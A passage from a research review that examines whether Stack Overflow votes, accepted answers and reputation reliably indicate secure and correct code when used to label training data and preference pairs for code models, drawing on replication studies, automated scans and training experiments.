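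A stricter rule will certainly lower the base rate, but its effect on the usefulness of votes is harder to predict. If voters treat CBC answers like any others, the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 under both sets of rules. The finding that votes barely track security could therefore hold even if the change of rules moved the base rate by 20 points, though the percentages after filtering would change.

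Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, checked whether the community had since repaired the insecure code from the 2017 study. The paper's extended version (2025) reports that they could trace 2,370 pieces of code, 687 of them labelled insecure. Between 2016 and 2023, edits changed the security label of nine pieces, all from insecure to secure, which is just over 1% of the insecure code. The other 678 insecure pieces kept their label over those seven years, which was ample time for votes to accumulate on them.

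The same check gives some support to the original labels. Jallow and Bugiel disagreed with the earlier team's label in six edited posts and had no such objection in 331 others. But they judged the code by the 2017 definitions, so the check doesn't measure how many answers would fail today's standards. They also counted 24,767 answers on related topics posted since the first study, an increase of 88%, and had no way to classify them.

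Nobody seems to have repeated the 2019 comparison of votes. Jallow and Bugiel repeated six studies of Stack Overflow code, but not this one. They left out many hand-labelled studies because results from different human judges are hard to compare. Larger studies that use automated scanners are easier to repeat, but the scanners make errors too.

### Copies and popular pages

The 2019 sample contains only copied code, so it leaves out every careful answer that nobody repeated. The team found that pages with sampled answers had more views than pages with excluded answers. That could be an advantage for studying the code that readers see. For a training set, though, the results may not hold for the little-read answers that make up most of the archive.

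The sample also contains near-identical answers, which provide less information than independent ones, so the true uncertainty about scores is wider than the 47% to 53% range above. The largest insecure group had 32 answers with near-identical code that accepted every certificate. Askers had accepted 13 of these answers, and 25 had no warning in either the answer or its comments.

The largest group of secure answers had 65 copies of code for setting up Facebook login on Android. Most of those answers were relevant to the question but did not solve the problem, and askers accepted only 18. Some secure answers may therefore have had low scores because they were unhelpful, and the comparison doesn't separate that from how voters respond to security.

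Removing duplicates, which many pipelines already do, may help more than keeping only accepted answers, because insecure code had more copies on average (3.8 per group of similar code, against 3.0 for secure code). Counting every copy, 58% of the security-related code in the sample was secure. Counting each group once raises this to 62% if the 40 groups containing both secure and insecure code count as insecure, or 64% if they are excluded. These two figures are also calculated from the study's counts, and apply only if the pipeline recognises similar code in differently worded answers. A pipeline that removes only identical pages would miss most of these copies.

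Insecure answers were on pages with an average of 36,580 views, about twice the 18,713 for secure answers, so more people could have voted on them. This could explain a large part of the gap in average scores, but apparently not all of it, because dividing average score by average views gives 0.38 votes per thousand views for insecure answers and 0.27 for secure ones. The same calculation for the 2017 study gives the opposite result, with 0.54 for insecure answers and 1.11 for secure ones. These ratios are not real voting rates, since views are counted for the whole page and most readers never vote. The disagreement between the two studies is a good reason not to build a label from votes per view.

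### Comparing answers to the same question

The comparison that matters most for preference pairs, between answers on the same page, is still missing. Pooled figures can give a completely different result, as a made-up example shows:

| Page | Scores of safe answers | Scores of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Popular question about a certificate error | 100 | 90, 80, 70 |
| Obscure question about encryption | 5, 4, 3 | 2 |

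Across both pages, unsafe answers average 60.5 votes and safe ones 28. A random safe answer outscores a random unsafe one in only 7 of the 16 pairings. Yet on each page, every safe answer outscores every unsafe one, so votes would label all six useful pairs correctly. The unsafe answers have the higher average only because most of them are on the popular page. With different vote counts, votes could look useful in the pooled data even if the unsafe answers scored higher on every page.

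The pooled result from 2019 therefore can't show whether votes work for preference pairs. The acceptance result has the same limitation, because an asker chooses among the answers on one page, and sometimes none of them is safe.

For *Secure Coding Practices in Java* (2018), Meng, Nagy and colleagues read whole threads, including the answers that askers had turned down. In one thread about storing passwords, the asker accepted an insecure suggestion from a user with 55,600 reputation over the correct fix from a user with 29,000. The reputation filter, with its threshold of 20,000, would keep both answers. Labelling the pair by acceptance or by reputation would teach a preference model to favor the insecure answer.

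That is a single case, and Meng and colleagues don't report how often it happens. They did find that askers accepted an insecure fix in nine of ten threads about encrypted connections. In five of twelve threads about a protection against forged web requests, askers accepted advice to switch the protection off. These samples are small, and every thread in them had an accepted answer. Meng and colleagues also did not count how many of the threads offered a secure alternative. A thread without one provides no pair of answers from which a model could learn to prefer the secure one.

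*The impact of surface features on choice of (in)secure answers* (Van Der Linden, Williams and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that compared answers within a thread. The experiment tested which answer readers choose, not whether real votes favor the safe one.

A direct test would not need to be very large. Researchers would collect pages that have at least one safe and one unsafe answer, take one such pair from each page, and count how often the safe answer has the higher score. About 200 pages would usually be enough to distinguish a 60% rate from chance, and about 800 would be enough for 55%. The published labelled data from the 2019 study would be a start, but its sampling method will often have picked up one answer from a page and missed the others. Researchers would have to label the missing answers by hand and record which answer was posted first, because early answers have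 more time to collect votes.

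## Automated scans of answers and what changed when they were repeated

Chen, Fischer and colleagues read 8,690 pieces of code to get the 1,429 labelled Java answers in their 2019 study. Researchers who want to cover a whole programming language have to automate the labelling. Three teams did this, one for Python, one for C and C++, and one for a mix of C, C++ and Android code. Jallow and Bugiel repeated all three scans on newer data in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*. Some numbers changed a great deal, often for reasons that had little to do with the code on the site.

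### Three ways to label code with a program

The simplest method is string matching, which searches for text that often appears in insecure code. Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz (2019), in *Snakes in Paradise?*, applied it to 529,054 code blocks from 44,966 answers about Python. They used only questions linked to from Python files on GitHub. The search covered six kinds of insecure practice, including weak ciphers and code injection (letting an outsider's text run as code). Firouzi and Ghafari report that it flagged 3,685 blocks.

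String matching ignores context. *SOSecure* (2025), which describes a system that uses Stack Overflow comments to make AI-written code safer, gives the example of a web page that runs a command from a visitor's request on the server with the setting `shell=True`. A search for `shell=True` would catch this, but it would also flag a script that only runs one fixed, harmless command, and an answer that quotes the line to warn against it.

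Static analysis examines the structure of code without running it, and can detect, for instance, a variable that is used before it has a value. In *A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran the static analyser Cppcheck on 646,716 pieces of C and C++ code. It raised 154,198 alarms, but 129,395 were syntax errors, mostly because people post fragments rather than whole programs. After dropping those, the team had 11,748 pieces of code with a weakness in at least one version. They checked 100 of the remaining alarms by hand, and 85 were correct.

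A correct alarm can point to a minor weakness. More than half of the weaknesses in the current versions of answers were uninitialised variables or similar resources, and the team found no entry for that type in a public database of real-world vulnerabilities. Reads or writes outside a memory buffer, which are much more dangerous, made up 4%. *Does Collaborative Editing Help Mitigate Security Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Shared IoT Code Examples?* (2022) also used Cppcheck and switched off several kinds of alarm, such as the one for variables that the code sets but never uses.

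The third method looks for signs that somebody has already fixed a security problem. *Dicos* (Hong, Woo and Lee, 2021) describes a tool that compares the first and latest versions of an answer. It looks for changed calls to security-sensitive functions, changes in the order or conditions in which the code runs, and new security-related words in the text or comments. If it finds at least two of these signs, it labels the first version insecure. In one example, a 2008 answer gave a C function for trimming spaces from a string. Commenters warned that the function could go wrong on an empty string, and the answer's author added a check.

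The team collected 1,958,283 answers but could test only the 668,520 that had been edited. DICOS flagged 12,458 of them. By the team's own manual check, its precision (the share of flagged posts that are insecure) was 91%, and its recall (the share of insecure posts that it flags) was 93%. Those figures don't cover insecure answers that were never edited, because DICOS cannot flag them.

DICOS is risky as a training filter because removing every answer it flags would discard many that had since been repaired and keep all the insecure ones that nobody had edited.

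### What false alarms do to a comparison

Suppose a share p of answers is insecure. A scanner flags a share s of the insecure answers and, by mistake, a share f of the secure ones. Then:

flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose that 2% of accepted answers and 4% of other answers are insecure, and that the scanner has s = 90% and f = 10%. It flags 11.6% of the accepted answers and 13.2% of the others. The other answers are twice as likely to be insecure, but they are flagged only 14% more often, because most of the flags in both groups are false.

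The scan can also get the direction of the difference wrong. If accepted answers contain more code, the scanner has more chances to make a mistake on them. With f = 14% for accepted answers and everything else unchanged, it flags 15.5% of them, which makes them look worse than the others. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

A scanner's false positives also shrink measured differences in reputation. If only one in five flagged answers is really insecure, a true Cliff's delta of 0.15 between the reputations of users who posted secure answers and those who posted insecure ones would be measured as about 0.03. A finding of "no difference" from a noisy scanner is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding from answers that experts have read.

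### Accepted answers

Rahman and colleagues found insecure code in 7.1% of all the Python answers and in 9.8% of the 7,444 accepted ones, which implies a rate of about 6.6% for answers that were not accepted. Secure answers were therefore only 0.70 times as likely to be accepted as insecure ones (a likelihood ratio of 0.70). Keeping only accepted answers would have lowered the share of secure answers from 92.9% to 90.2%. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the cause may only be that accepted answers contain more code for a string search to match.

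When Jallow and Bugiel ran the same search on data from June 2022, 2.2% of accepted answers were insecure. They don't give a rate for all answers, so the likelihood ratio can't be calculated, but they report that 4.9% of questions had at least one insecure answer, down from 18.1%. If each of those questions still had about 1.6 insecure answers, as in the original sample, about 1.3% of all answers would be insecure, and accepted answers would again be insecure more often than average. This rough guess gives no reason to think acceptance had become a better label.

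For C and C++, Zhang and colleagues report that 73.4% of the weaknesses were in answers that askers had not accepted. This favors accepted answers only if less than 73.4% of all answers were unaccepted, and the paper doesn't give that share. In the Python sample, 83% of answers were unaccepted. If the share was similar for C and C++, unaccepted answers had proportionally fewer weaknesses than accepted ones.

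DICOS originally flagged 1.67% of accepted posts and 1.99% of the others. In the replication, the figures were 7.72% and 6.61%, reversing the order. Neither result is strong evidence. Jallow and Bugiel checked 1,788 flagged posts by hand and found only 194 insecure, a precision of 11%, compared with the original 91%. If precision were 10% for accepted posts and 12% for the others, accepted posts would again have the lower rate of insecure code. The two new percentages also can't both be shares of the posts that the tool tested, because it flagged only 2.9% of those overall.

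The published version of the tool probably caused much of the loss of precision, which Jallow and Bugiel attribute to changes in the code on Stack Overflow. They found bugs and unfinished parts in the tool, and its method of matching old code to new produced many false alarms. On data from the same date as the original study, it flagged 26,550 posts instead of 12,458. Using newer data raised the count only to about 30,300. Jallow and Bugiel don't report the tool's precision on the older data, which would have helped settle the question.

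### Reputation and score

In the Python study, reputation made no detectable difference. Rahman and colleagues adjusted reputation for length of membership and got a Cliff's delta of 0.01. The replication got 0.03, which means that choosing the better answer by reputation would work about 51 or 52 times in 100. The replication also prints a p-value of 6.2, which is impossible, so the delta is the figure to use. *Share, But Be Aware* (2019) scanned 5,822 Python Gists, which are short pieces of code shared on GitHub, and also found no significant relationship between insecure code and the author's reputation.

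The C and C++ study is the main exception. Zhang and colleagues calculated each user's reputation on the day they posted or edited a piece of code. The median was 5,358 points for versions without a detected weakness, 1,760 for versions with one weakness and 376 for versions with eight or more. The difference was statistically significant and remained after adjusting for how long users had been members.

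This is the best evidence from any of the scans that a crowd signal can track code quality. Most of Cppcheck's alarms were correct, and the gap in medians is large. Experience also plausibly helps more with uninitialised variables than with cryptography, since initialising variables is a basic part of writing C. A cut-off at 5,358 points would have kept half of the versions without a detected weakness and fewer than half of those with one. The paper doesn't give the second share, so the likelihood ratio is unknown.

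Jallow and Bugiel found a correlation of −0.02 between reputation and the number of weaknesses. In their linear model, reputation explained about 0.1% of the variation. They call the effect extremely small, and by that measure it is. But Zhang and colleagues compared ranks, whereas a linear model depends heavily on the few users with very high reputation, some of whom have more than 500,000 points. The same data could contain both a threefold gap in medians and a correlation close to zero. The replication is a good reason not to expect much from reputation, but it doesn't show that the original difference has gone away.

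The number of times a user had posted or revised C and C++ code was a somewhat better predictor in the replication. Its correlation with the share of that user's code that had weaknesses was −0.19, which explains 3.6% of the variation. An author's experience in the relevant language would probably be a better label than total reputation, though still a very weak one.

Of the three original studies, only the one on C and C++ tested whether answers' scores correlated with their weaknesses. The median score was 0 or 1 regardless of how many weaknesses an answer had. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the correlation was not significant, but they report a p-value of 0.01, which most researchers would call significant. They don't give the size of the correlation, so the scans add very little to what the hand-labelled Java answers show about votes.

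None of the scans compared answers to the same question, though the Python data could support such a comparison. About 1,970 questions in that data had at least one flagged answer, and questions in the sample had four answers on average. Someone would first need to confirm the labels by hand on a few hundred of those question pages.

### Why the rates moved

The number of flagged pieces of code rose from 11,748 in the original C and C++ study to 30,254 in the replication. Jallow and Bugiel conclude that the newer data has proportionally more vulnerable code. Their appendix gives results for an old and a new version of Cppcheck on both the 2018 and the 2022 data, which makes it possible to check this conclusion. The percentages below are calculated from those counts and use all pieces of code with at least five lines.

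| | Data from 2018 | Data from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck 1.86 | 16,533 (2.3%) | 20,450 (2.2%) |
| Cppcheck 2.13 | 24,699 (3.4%) | 30,254 (3.2%) |

With the same version of Cppcheck, the flagged share fell slightly between 2018 and 2022. Upgrading Cppcheck raised the share by about half on the same data. The rest of the increase came from rebuilding the original method, which the replicators had to do without its code or its Cppcheck version number. They tried 15 versions and chose the closest match. They reported results from the newest version because researchers repeating the study later would probably use it. That choice is reasonable, but it means the headline increase is not evidence that Stack Overflow became less secure.

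The 2.3% is a share of all 724,784 pieces in the 2018 data, but Cppcheck 1.86 could read only 170,974 of them. The rest were in other languages, were not code or were too incomplete to analyse. Without them, the flagged share is 9.7%.

The fall in the Python rates is also hard to interpret. The newer sample has 61% more answers but 55% fewer blocks of code, and later edits are very unlikely to have removed that many. The number of blocks flagged for code injection rose from 2,319 to 5,734, while the share of questions with an insecure answer fell by almost three quarters. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures, so the drop from 9.8% to 2.2% isn't good evidence that newer copies of the site are safer to train on.

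Other comparisons vary just as widely. About 31% of the Python Gists had at least one problem, compared with 7.1% of the Python answers, but the Gist study looked for 13 kinds of problem, including passwords written into the code. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) found 69 insecure answers by hand, while DICOS flagged 7,241 in the same data. A scan of 336,643 pieces of JavaScript found rule violations in every one, mostly matters of style such as missing semicolons.

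Results for Java cryptography were the most stable, although Jallow and Bugiel could test them only in part. As with the 2017 study, they could not rerun the program that had labelled a larger collection from 2018, so they checked whether later edits would have changed the labels. Eight of the 16,343 pieces of code would have had a different label by 2023. But the shares of insecure answer code in the two collections were 29% and 66%, so stable labels within a collection are little guide to the rate on the site as a whole.

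A base rate from one of these scans therefore shouldn't be applied to another language, date or tool. The finding that acceptance and reputation are weak security labels is more general, appearing in Python answers and Gists and in the Java answers that experts labelled by hand. For C and C++, reputation may help a little. The experts' result matters most here, because false alarms could hide a real difference in the scans but can't explain why experts found almost no difference.

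### Votes that belong to an earlier version

Jallow and Bugiel describe a C answer from January 2013 that had three weaknesses. It failed to close files in two places and never released some memory. The code stayed unchanged until July 2020, when an edit fixed the two file problems. Votes cast before the edit still count toward the answer's score.

Counting votes from before a security fix can change which answer a preference model is trained to favor. Suppose an answer has 60 net votes, 50 from before the fix and 10 from after it. Anthropic's formula for preference pairs gives it a grade of 6 before any bonus for acceptance, or 3 if only the votes since the fix count. An answer that was safe from the start and has 30 votes would get a 5, which ranks it below the fixed answer if all votes count and above it if only the later ones do.

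Resetting the score after every edit would be a poor solution. In the older Java collection, 331 posts had edits to their labelled code between 2016 and 2023. In 256 of them, the changes were cosmetic, such as new formatting or variable names, so the earlier votes were still valid evidence of what people thought of the code. Only 53 had an edit that affected security. To tell these kinds of edit apart, a pipeline would already have to assess the security of the code without the votes.

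It is unclear how often edits remove weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues found that 31% of the C and C++ code with weaknesses had been revised. Of the revised pieces, 33% ended up with fewer weaknesses and 15% with more. In the replication, the last two figures were only 3.8% and 2.3%. Most of the drop must come from the change of tools and methods, not from new edits. Zhang and colleagues counted 1,218 improved pieces by the end of 2018, but the replication found 221 by 2022, although the old edits should still be in the history.

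In both studies, most of the pieces of code with weaknesses were never revised (69% in the original and 81% in the replication), so the votes on those answers apply to the code that is there now. Votes inherited from earlier versions are therefore probably a smaller source of label error than votes cast directly for insecure code.

Readers sometimes notice problems without anyone fixing them. Jallow and Bugiel classified 8.1% of 49 million comments as relevant to security. These comments were on about 3.1 million posts, only 3% of which also had an edit whose description mentioned security. The true share of repaired posts may be higher, because most edits have no description, and the keyword-based classifier makes mistakes. Still, a pipeline that keeps answers and scores but drops comments will lose many warnings the community has written.

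Even a correct fix may be rejected. Zhang and colleagues suggested edits to 40 answers with weaknesses, and the site's users and moderators accepted 25. They rejected some of the others on the grounds that the change should have been a comment or a separate answer.

### Training on a dated copy

A model learns from a copy of Stack Overflow made on a particular date, so later fixes don't reach it unless the developer gets a new copy and trains again. Training data from December 2018 would include the C answer with all three weaknesses. A copy could also include a dangerous edit that was on the site for only a few hours, and an attacker who knew the copy date could time an edit to match.

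Copies can stay in use for a long time. SOTorrent, a version of the Stack Overflow data with the full history of each piece of code, had its last official release in December 2020, so Jallow and Bugiel had to build a newer one. A developer who downloads the last official release gets code and scores that are now six years old.

For Java cryptography, updating the 2018 collection to 2023 would have changed only eight labels out of more than 16,000. Mixing dates is a bigger risk than using an old copy. If a developer combines security labels from a 2018 scan, scores from a 2022 copy and the current text of each answer, some labels will describe code that is no longer there. This mistake is especially easy to make with DICOS, because its label applies to the first version of an answer, while most datasets contain the latest one. Each security label needs to be stored with the exact version of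 the code it describes.

The newest data in these scans is from June 2022, or September 2023 for Java. No published scan seems to compare votes with security on answers from 2024 or later.

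## Correctness, and why voters reward code that works over code that is safe

Voters usually try an answer only on the example in the question, so votes are weak evidence that the code also handles unusual inputs and newer software versions, as correct code must. Votes may still track correctness better than security, because most voters can run an answer but few can test it for vulnerabilities.

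### Code that works most of the time

An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs. Many of these functions need extra steps to work reliably. For example, a Java program should close a file after using it, and check that a list has another item before retrieving it. Code without these steps can run well when a voter tries it, then crash on an empty list or after opening a few thousand files.

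*Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?* (Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2018) looked for such mistakes in Stack Overflow posts that used any of 100 Java methods. The researchers' tool searched more than 380,000 Java projects on GitHub to find how programmers usually call each method. The researchers confirmed 180 of these usage patterns, and the tool then flagged posts that departed from them.

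The tool flagged 31% of 217,818 posts. Zhang and colleagues read 400 of the flagged posts and judged that 289 could harm a program that reused the code. If that share holds for all the flagged posts, about 22% of all the posts checked had a real problem. Accepted and upvoted posts were not necessarily more reliable than others. So votes don't seem to identify even this kind of correctness, although the tool's false alarms may hide a modest difference between these posts and the rest.

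Posts with a misuse also had more views on average, according to a summary of the study on Chuniversiteit, a site about software research. The summary suggests that popular answers are written to be simple and readable, not for real-world conditions. Such answers may suit a reader who adds the missing checks later, but a model trained on them gets only the code without those checks.

### Answers that were already out of date

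Code can also become wrong when the software around it changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched comments for words such as "deprecated" and "outdated" and found 52,177 answers that someone seemed to be calling obsolete. A manual check found that about a quarter were false alarms. For example, one commenter had only said that PHP changes a lot and that the code might become deprecated.

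Of the 52,177 answers, 58.4% received the comment within 24 hours of posting, so they were probably out of date from the start. The share may be lower among all obsolete answers on the site, because new answers get more attention and an answer that goes out of date after five years may never get a comment.

In the hand-checked sample, 63.8% of the obsolete answers could still be used, at least with older software, while the rest no longer worked or were no longer valid. Someone who tried one of the usable answers on an older system would have had no reason to withhold a vote.

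### Stack Overflow helped developers finish tasks, but less safely

*How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) describes a laboratory study of 54 Android developers, most of them students. Each participant was either limited to Stack Overflow, the official Android documentation or two books, or free to use any source. They had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks. In one task, an app's encrypted connection failed because the server's certificate had the wrong name. Participants could make an exception for that one certificate or switch off the check altogether.

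The researchers had confirmed that every source contained a secure solution to every task. They did not explicitly ask for secure code in the instructions. They then judged whether each solution worked and, if it did, whether it was secure.

| Source allowed | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 (67% of tasks) | 18 | 17 | 51% |
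| Free choice | 29 (just over half) | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| Books | 37 (66%) | 27 | 10 | 73% |
| Official documentation | 21 (40%) | 18 | 3 | 86% |

The Stack Overflow group and the documentation group produced the same number of secure working solutions, but the Stack Overflow group also produced 17 insecure ones, against 3 for the documentation group. Despite the small groups, the difference in the share of working solutions that were secure was statistically significant (p = 0.005). People with the documentation often understood what to do but couldn't write the code, while people with Stack Overflow could usually find code to paste in.

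A training pipeline that kept any code that ran would have accepted all 35 solutions from the Stack Overflow group, almost half of which were insecure. The participants wrote these solutions under time pressure, so the figure is not an estimate of how many Stack Overflow answers are insecure.

Professional experience helped people finish but made almost no difference to security. The 14 professionals completed 2.8 tasks on average, and 69% of their solutions were secure. The other participants completed 2.1 tasks on average, and 66% of their solutions were secure. Only four participants used the words "secure" or "security" in a search. Some used code they recognised as dangerous, including one who said "I know this is a very bad idea" before using it.

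Acar and colleagues also looked at the votes on 41 relevant Stack Overflow threads that participants had opened. Threads with ready-to-use code had a median of 12 upvotes, compared with 2.5 for threads without any (p = 0.002). The median was 145 for threads with secure code and 14 for threads with insecure code, but so few threads had code that this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

These totals cover whole threads, so they don't show which answer people voted for. They do suggest that voters like code they can use right away. They don't suggest that voters prefer insecure code, which is consistent with the hand-labelled Java answers, where secure and insecure ones ranked about equally by score.

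### How well developers recognise secure code

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, measured how well developers judge security when asked to. They recruited 18 developers, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience, and showed them pairs of Python programs written for the same task. In 660 pairs, one program was correct and the other failed a test. In another 207, one program had a weakness that a security scanner detected, and the other was a version that an AI model repaired.

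Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The team counted a tie as half right, which gave scores of 84.9% for correctness and 59.7% for security. Removing the half points shows what happened more clearly:

| | Picked the better program | Saw no difference | Picked the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

When the developers preferred one program on security, they were right 87% of the time. Their main difficulty was that they saw no difference in almost three quarters of the pairs. None of them reported low confidence in their security judgements, so they weren't aware of having missed much. Their notes partly explain the gap between the two scores. They could test correctness by running the program, but judging security took specialist knowledge.

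Some of the ties may have been reasonable, because "secure" meant only that the program no longer set off the scanner, and the original weakness may not always have mattered in practice. But the difference was detectable, since several AI models from 2024 picked the repaired program in more than 98% of pairs.

If voters decided these pairs and the ties split evenly, the secure program would win about 60% of the time. But voters would probably break ties on other grounds, such as which program is shorter or easier to paste in. If they chose the insecure program in more than 63% of the ties, it would win most of the pairs. Most of the security labels would then be wrong, even though voters are usually right when they notice a security difference.

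Voting on a real site is also harder than this test. Liu and colleagues asked developers specifically about security, and the developers spent about nine minutes on each security or efficiency judgement. A Stack Overflow voter isn't asked about security and probably spends far less time. In another part of the study, the developers chose which of two programs they would use, and only 145 of 309 pairs produced a preference without conflicting judgements.

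### A missing protection causes no error

Anyone who tries code that doesn't compile sees it fail. A missing check for an empty list may cause a crash a week later, but someone still sees the crash. An empty certificate check causes no visible failure, even during an attack.

Such code can stay in use for a long time. In a 2017 study, Fischer and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1.3 million published Android apps contained security code matching a Stack Overflow post, and that 97.9% of those apps had at least one insecure piece. The apps worked well enough to publish, but in a 2019 paper the same group mentioned attacks on several well-known apps with such code that exposed passwords and credit card numbers. The attacks harmed the apps' users, who could not know which answer the developer had copied and so could not vote it down.

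Suppose 100 people try each of two answers to the certificate question. The unsafe answer, an empty check, works for 95 of them. The safe answer works for only 70, because the others get stuck loading the certificate. If everyone upvotes what works, the unsafe answer leads 95 to 70, and informed voters would have to make up the 25-vote difference.

Now suppose that a share k of the people who try the unsafe answer recognise the danger and downvote it:

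net votes for the unsafe answer = 95 × (1 − k) − 100 × k

The safe answer leads only if k is above about 13%. If the people who recognise the danger just withhold their upvotes, k has to be above 26%. On many questions, too few voters will know about certificates, and some of those who do won't have enough reputation to downvote.

The example also suggests that if the safe answer is as easy to use as the unsafe one, even a few informed voters can put it ahead. Votes should therefore be a better security label when a library's simplest option is also the safe one, though none of these studies tested that directly.

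### How an early lead grows

An answer that quickly clears the error may also get the first votes. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how much early votes matter by changing the initial ratings of comments on a social news site, in a five-month experiment covering 101,281 comments. They had to choose the comments at random because a highly rated comment may simply be good and would then get more upvotes anyway (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*).

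One false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote a comment and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. A false downvote had no clear lasting effect, because some users also downvoted the comment while others corrected the rating with upvotes.

A 25% advantage in votes can change a training label. Suppose two equally good answers would each have reached 20 votes, but one gets an early upvote and ends with 25. WorldPM's rule would label the answer with 25 as better. Anthropic's formula would give it a grade of 5 and the other a 4. VPO, which turns votes into a probability, would move its target only from 0.50 to 0.55.

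The 25% may not apply to programming answers. MIT News reports that upvotes attracted more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about IT, economics or general news. But a comment on IT news is quite different from code, which a reader can run before voting. On the other hand, Stack Overflow normally sorts answers by score, so an early upvote can also move an answer up the page.

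Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, studied sites much closer to Stack Overflow. They used 1.9 million answers from three of its sister sites, which cover English, mathematics and general computing. They couldn't assign votes at random, so they used differences in how soon and in what order answers arrived to estimate the effects of early votes and page position.

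With this method, early votes still led to more later votes, but the effect was about half as large as an ordinary regression had estimated. The regression had also understated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9. These estimates assume that, after accounting for the record of the answer's author, arrival time affects later votes only through early votes and position. That assumption is debatable, because people who answer quickly may write different kinds of answers.

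*Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) supports the finding about position with a separate experiment, in which paid workers picked the best answer to real questions from a site for English learners. Even a small change in an answer's position could raise its chance of being picked by up to 30% compared with a random order.

*The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) analysed votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities and found that people were more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it than before. The text was the same, so the acceptance mark itself probably drew some of the votes. A pipeline that adds a bonus for acceptance to an answer's score, as Anthropic's did, therefore partly counts the asker's opinion twice.

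Burghardt and colleagues also found that voters relied on how much of the page's text an answer took up. This complicates the idea that insecure answers win because they are short, although a long answer can contain short code.

### Whether warnings lead to corrections

Stack Overflow users can comment on a bad answer, edit it or post a better one, so a wrong label might later be corrected. The study of obsolete answers tests this fairly directly, because every answer in it had a comment pointing out the problem.

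Zhang and colleagues followed 669 answers that they had confirmed were obsolete. After the warning, users updated 20.5% of them, and in 6.3% of cases someone posted a new answer with current information. These reactions took 118 days on average. The team also looked for askers who had moved their acceptance mark to another answer and found none in the whole collection. (Zero is surprising for a collection of that size, and the public records may not keep acceptance marks that askers later withdrew.)

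Security problems probably get fixed less often than obsolete code. An asker who runs obsolete code may see an error message and report it, but insecure code produces no error to report. Jallow and Bugiel's replication found that edits had made only about 1% of the insecure Java code secure over seven years. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since many of those insecure answers had no warning.

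Answers that cite internet standards also suggest that people rarely make updates without a prompt. The obsolescence study found 10,793 answers that mentioned a standard that a newer one had since replaced. Users had updated 611 of them, or 5.7%. Some of the others may not have needed a change, because a new standard can leave most of the old advice intact.

Comments are no substitute for a correction. In their 2019 study, Fischer and colleagues found that insecure answers had more comments on average than secure ones. Some of those comments may have been warnings, but the insecure answers were also on busier pages. Ten of the threads that Acar and colleagues examined had only insecure code, and only three of those ten discussed the risk. Threads that discussed security had more upvotes than threads that didn't, so a warning doesn't necessarily reduce a thread's votes.

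Downvotes might not help much either. On the news site, other users tended to cancel out false downvotes. If Stack Overflow users react the same way, those who find that the code works could cancel out an expert's justified downvote on the empty certificate check. Nobody seems to have tested this on programming answers.

A pipeline could drop any answer with a comment that calls it obsolete. With the keyword search from the obsolescence study, it would lose about one sound answer for every three obsolete ones it removed. The loss would be small, because the search flagged only about 0.2% of the site's 23 million answers. The filter would also discard answers that had been updated since the comment, unless it compared the dates of the comment and the last edit. It would miss every outdated answer that nobody had commented on.

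## What happens to models trained on crowd signals

A label that is right only slightly more often than chance can still improve a model if there are enough examples. To find out whether votes help or harm, developers have to train models with and without them. Such tests of GitHub stars and Stack Exchange votes have produced opposite results, but none measured whether the models' code was secure.

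### Two tests of a five-star minimum

In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether popular projects make better training data. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on Python, Java and JavaScript. One model trained on 268 GB of code, and another trained only on the 83 GB that came from projects with at least five stars. More than 40% of the files in the full set came from projects with no stars.

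The main test measured pass@100, the estimated chance that at least one of a model's 100 attempts at a short programming problem passes hidden tests. The star filter lowered pass@100 by 3 to 6 percentage points across the three languages. In a second test, the models had to reproduce a missing line from a working function. The filter lowered accuracy from 64% to 54% for Java, from 61% to 57% for JavaScript and from 42% to 37% for Python. Before rounding, the drops were 5 to 11 points.

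The second model had less than a third of the data, but Ben Allal and colleagues thought this explained only part of the gap in pass@100, because the gap opened early in training. Each model trained on 118 billion tokens. At roughly three characters per token, the filtered files contain about 28 billion tokens, so the second model went through them about four times, while the other went through its files slightly more than once. For the first fifth or so of training, both models were still seeing new files. Repetition can't explain a gap that opens that early, so the gap probably comes from what the files contain.

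Another filter in the same study removed about 20% of the data by dropping files with very few or very many comments, and pass@100 on one of the two problem sets held steady or rose by up to 2 points. Losing some data therefore need not hurt, but the star filter removed more than three times as much, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

*OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2024) repeated the star comparison with two 1.5-billion-parameter models and the same five-star minimum. The model trained on all the code again did better, even though the model trained on the filtered code had a lower training loss, meaning it better predicted its own training data. The team attributes this to the starred code being cleaner but less varied. Less varied code is easier to predict, but it prepares a model less well for unfamiliar problems.

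Huang and colleagues also found a good deal of well-structured, algorithm-rich code in what they call the filtered data. They presumably mean code that the filter removed, since they give this finding as a reason not to filter by stars.

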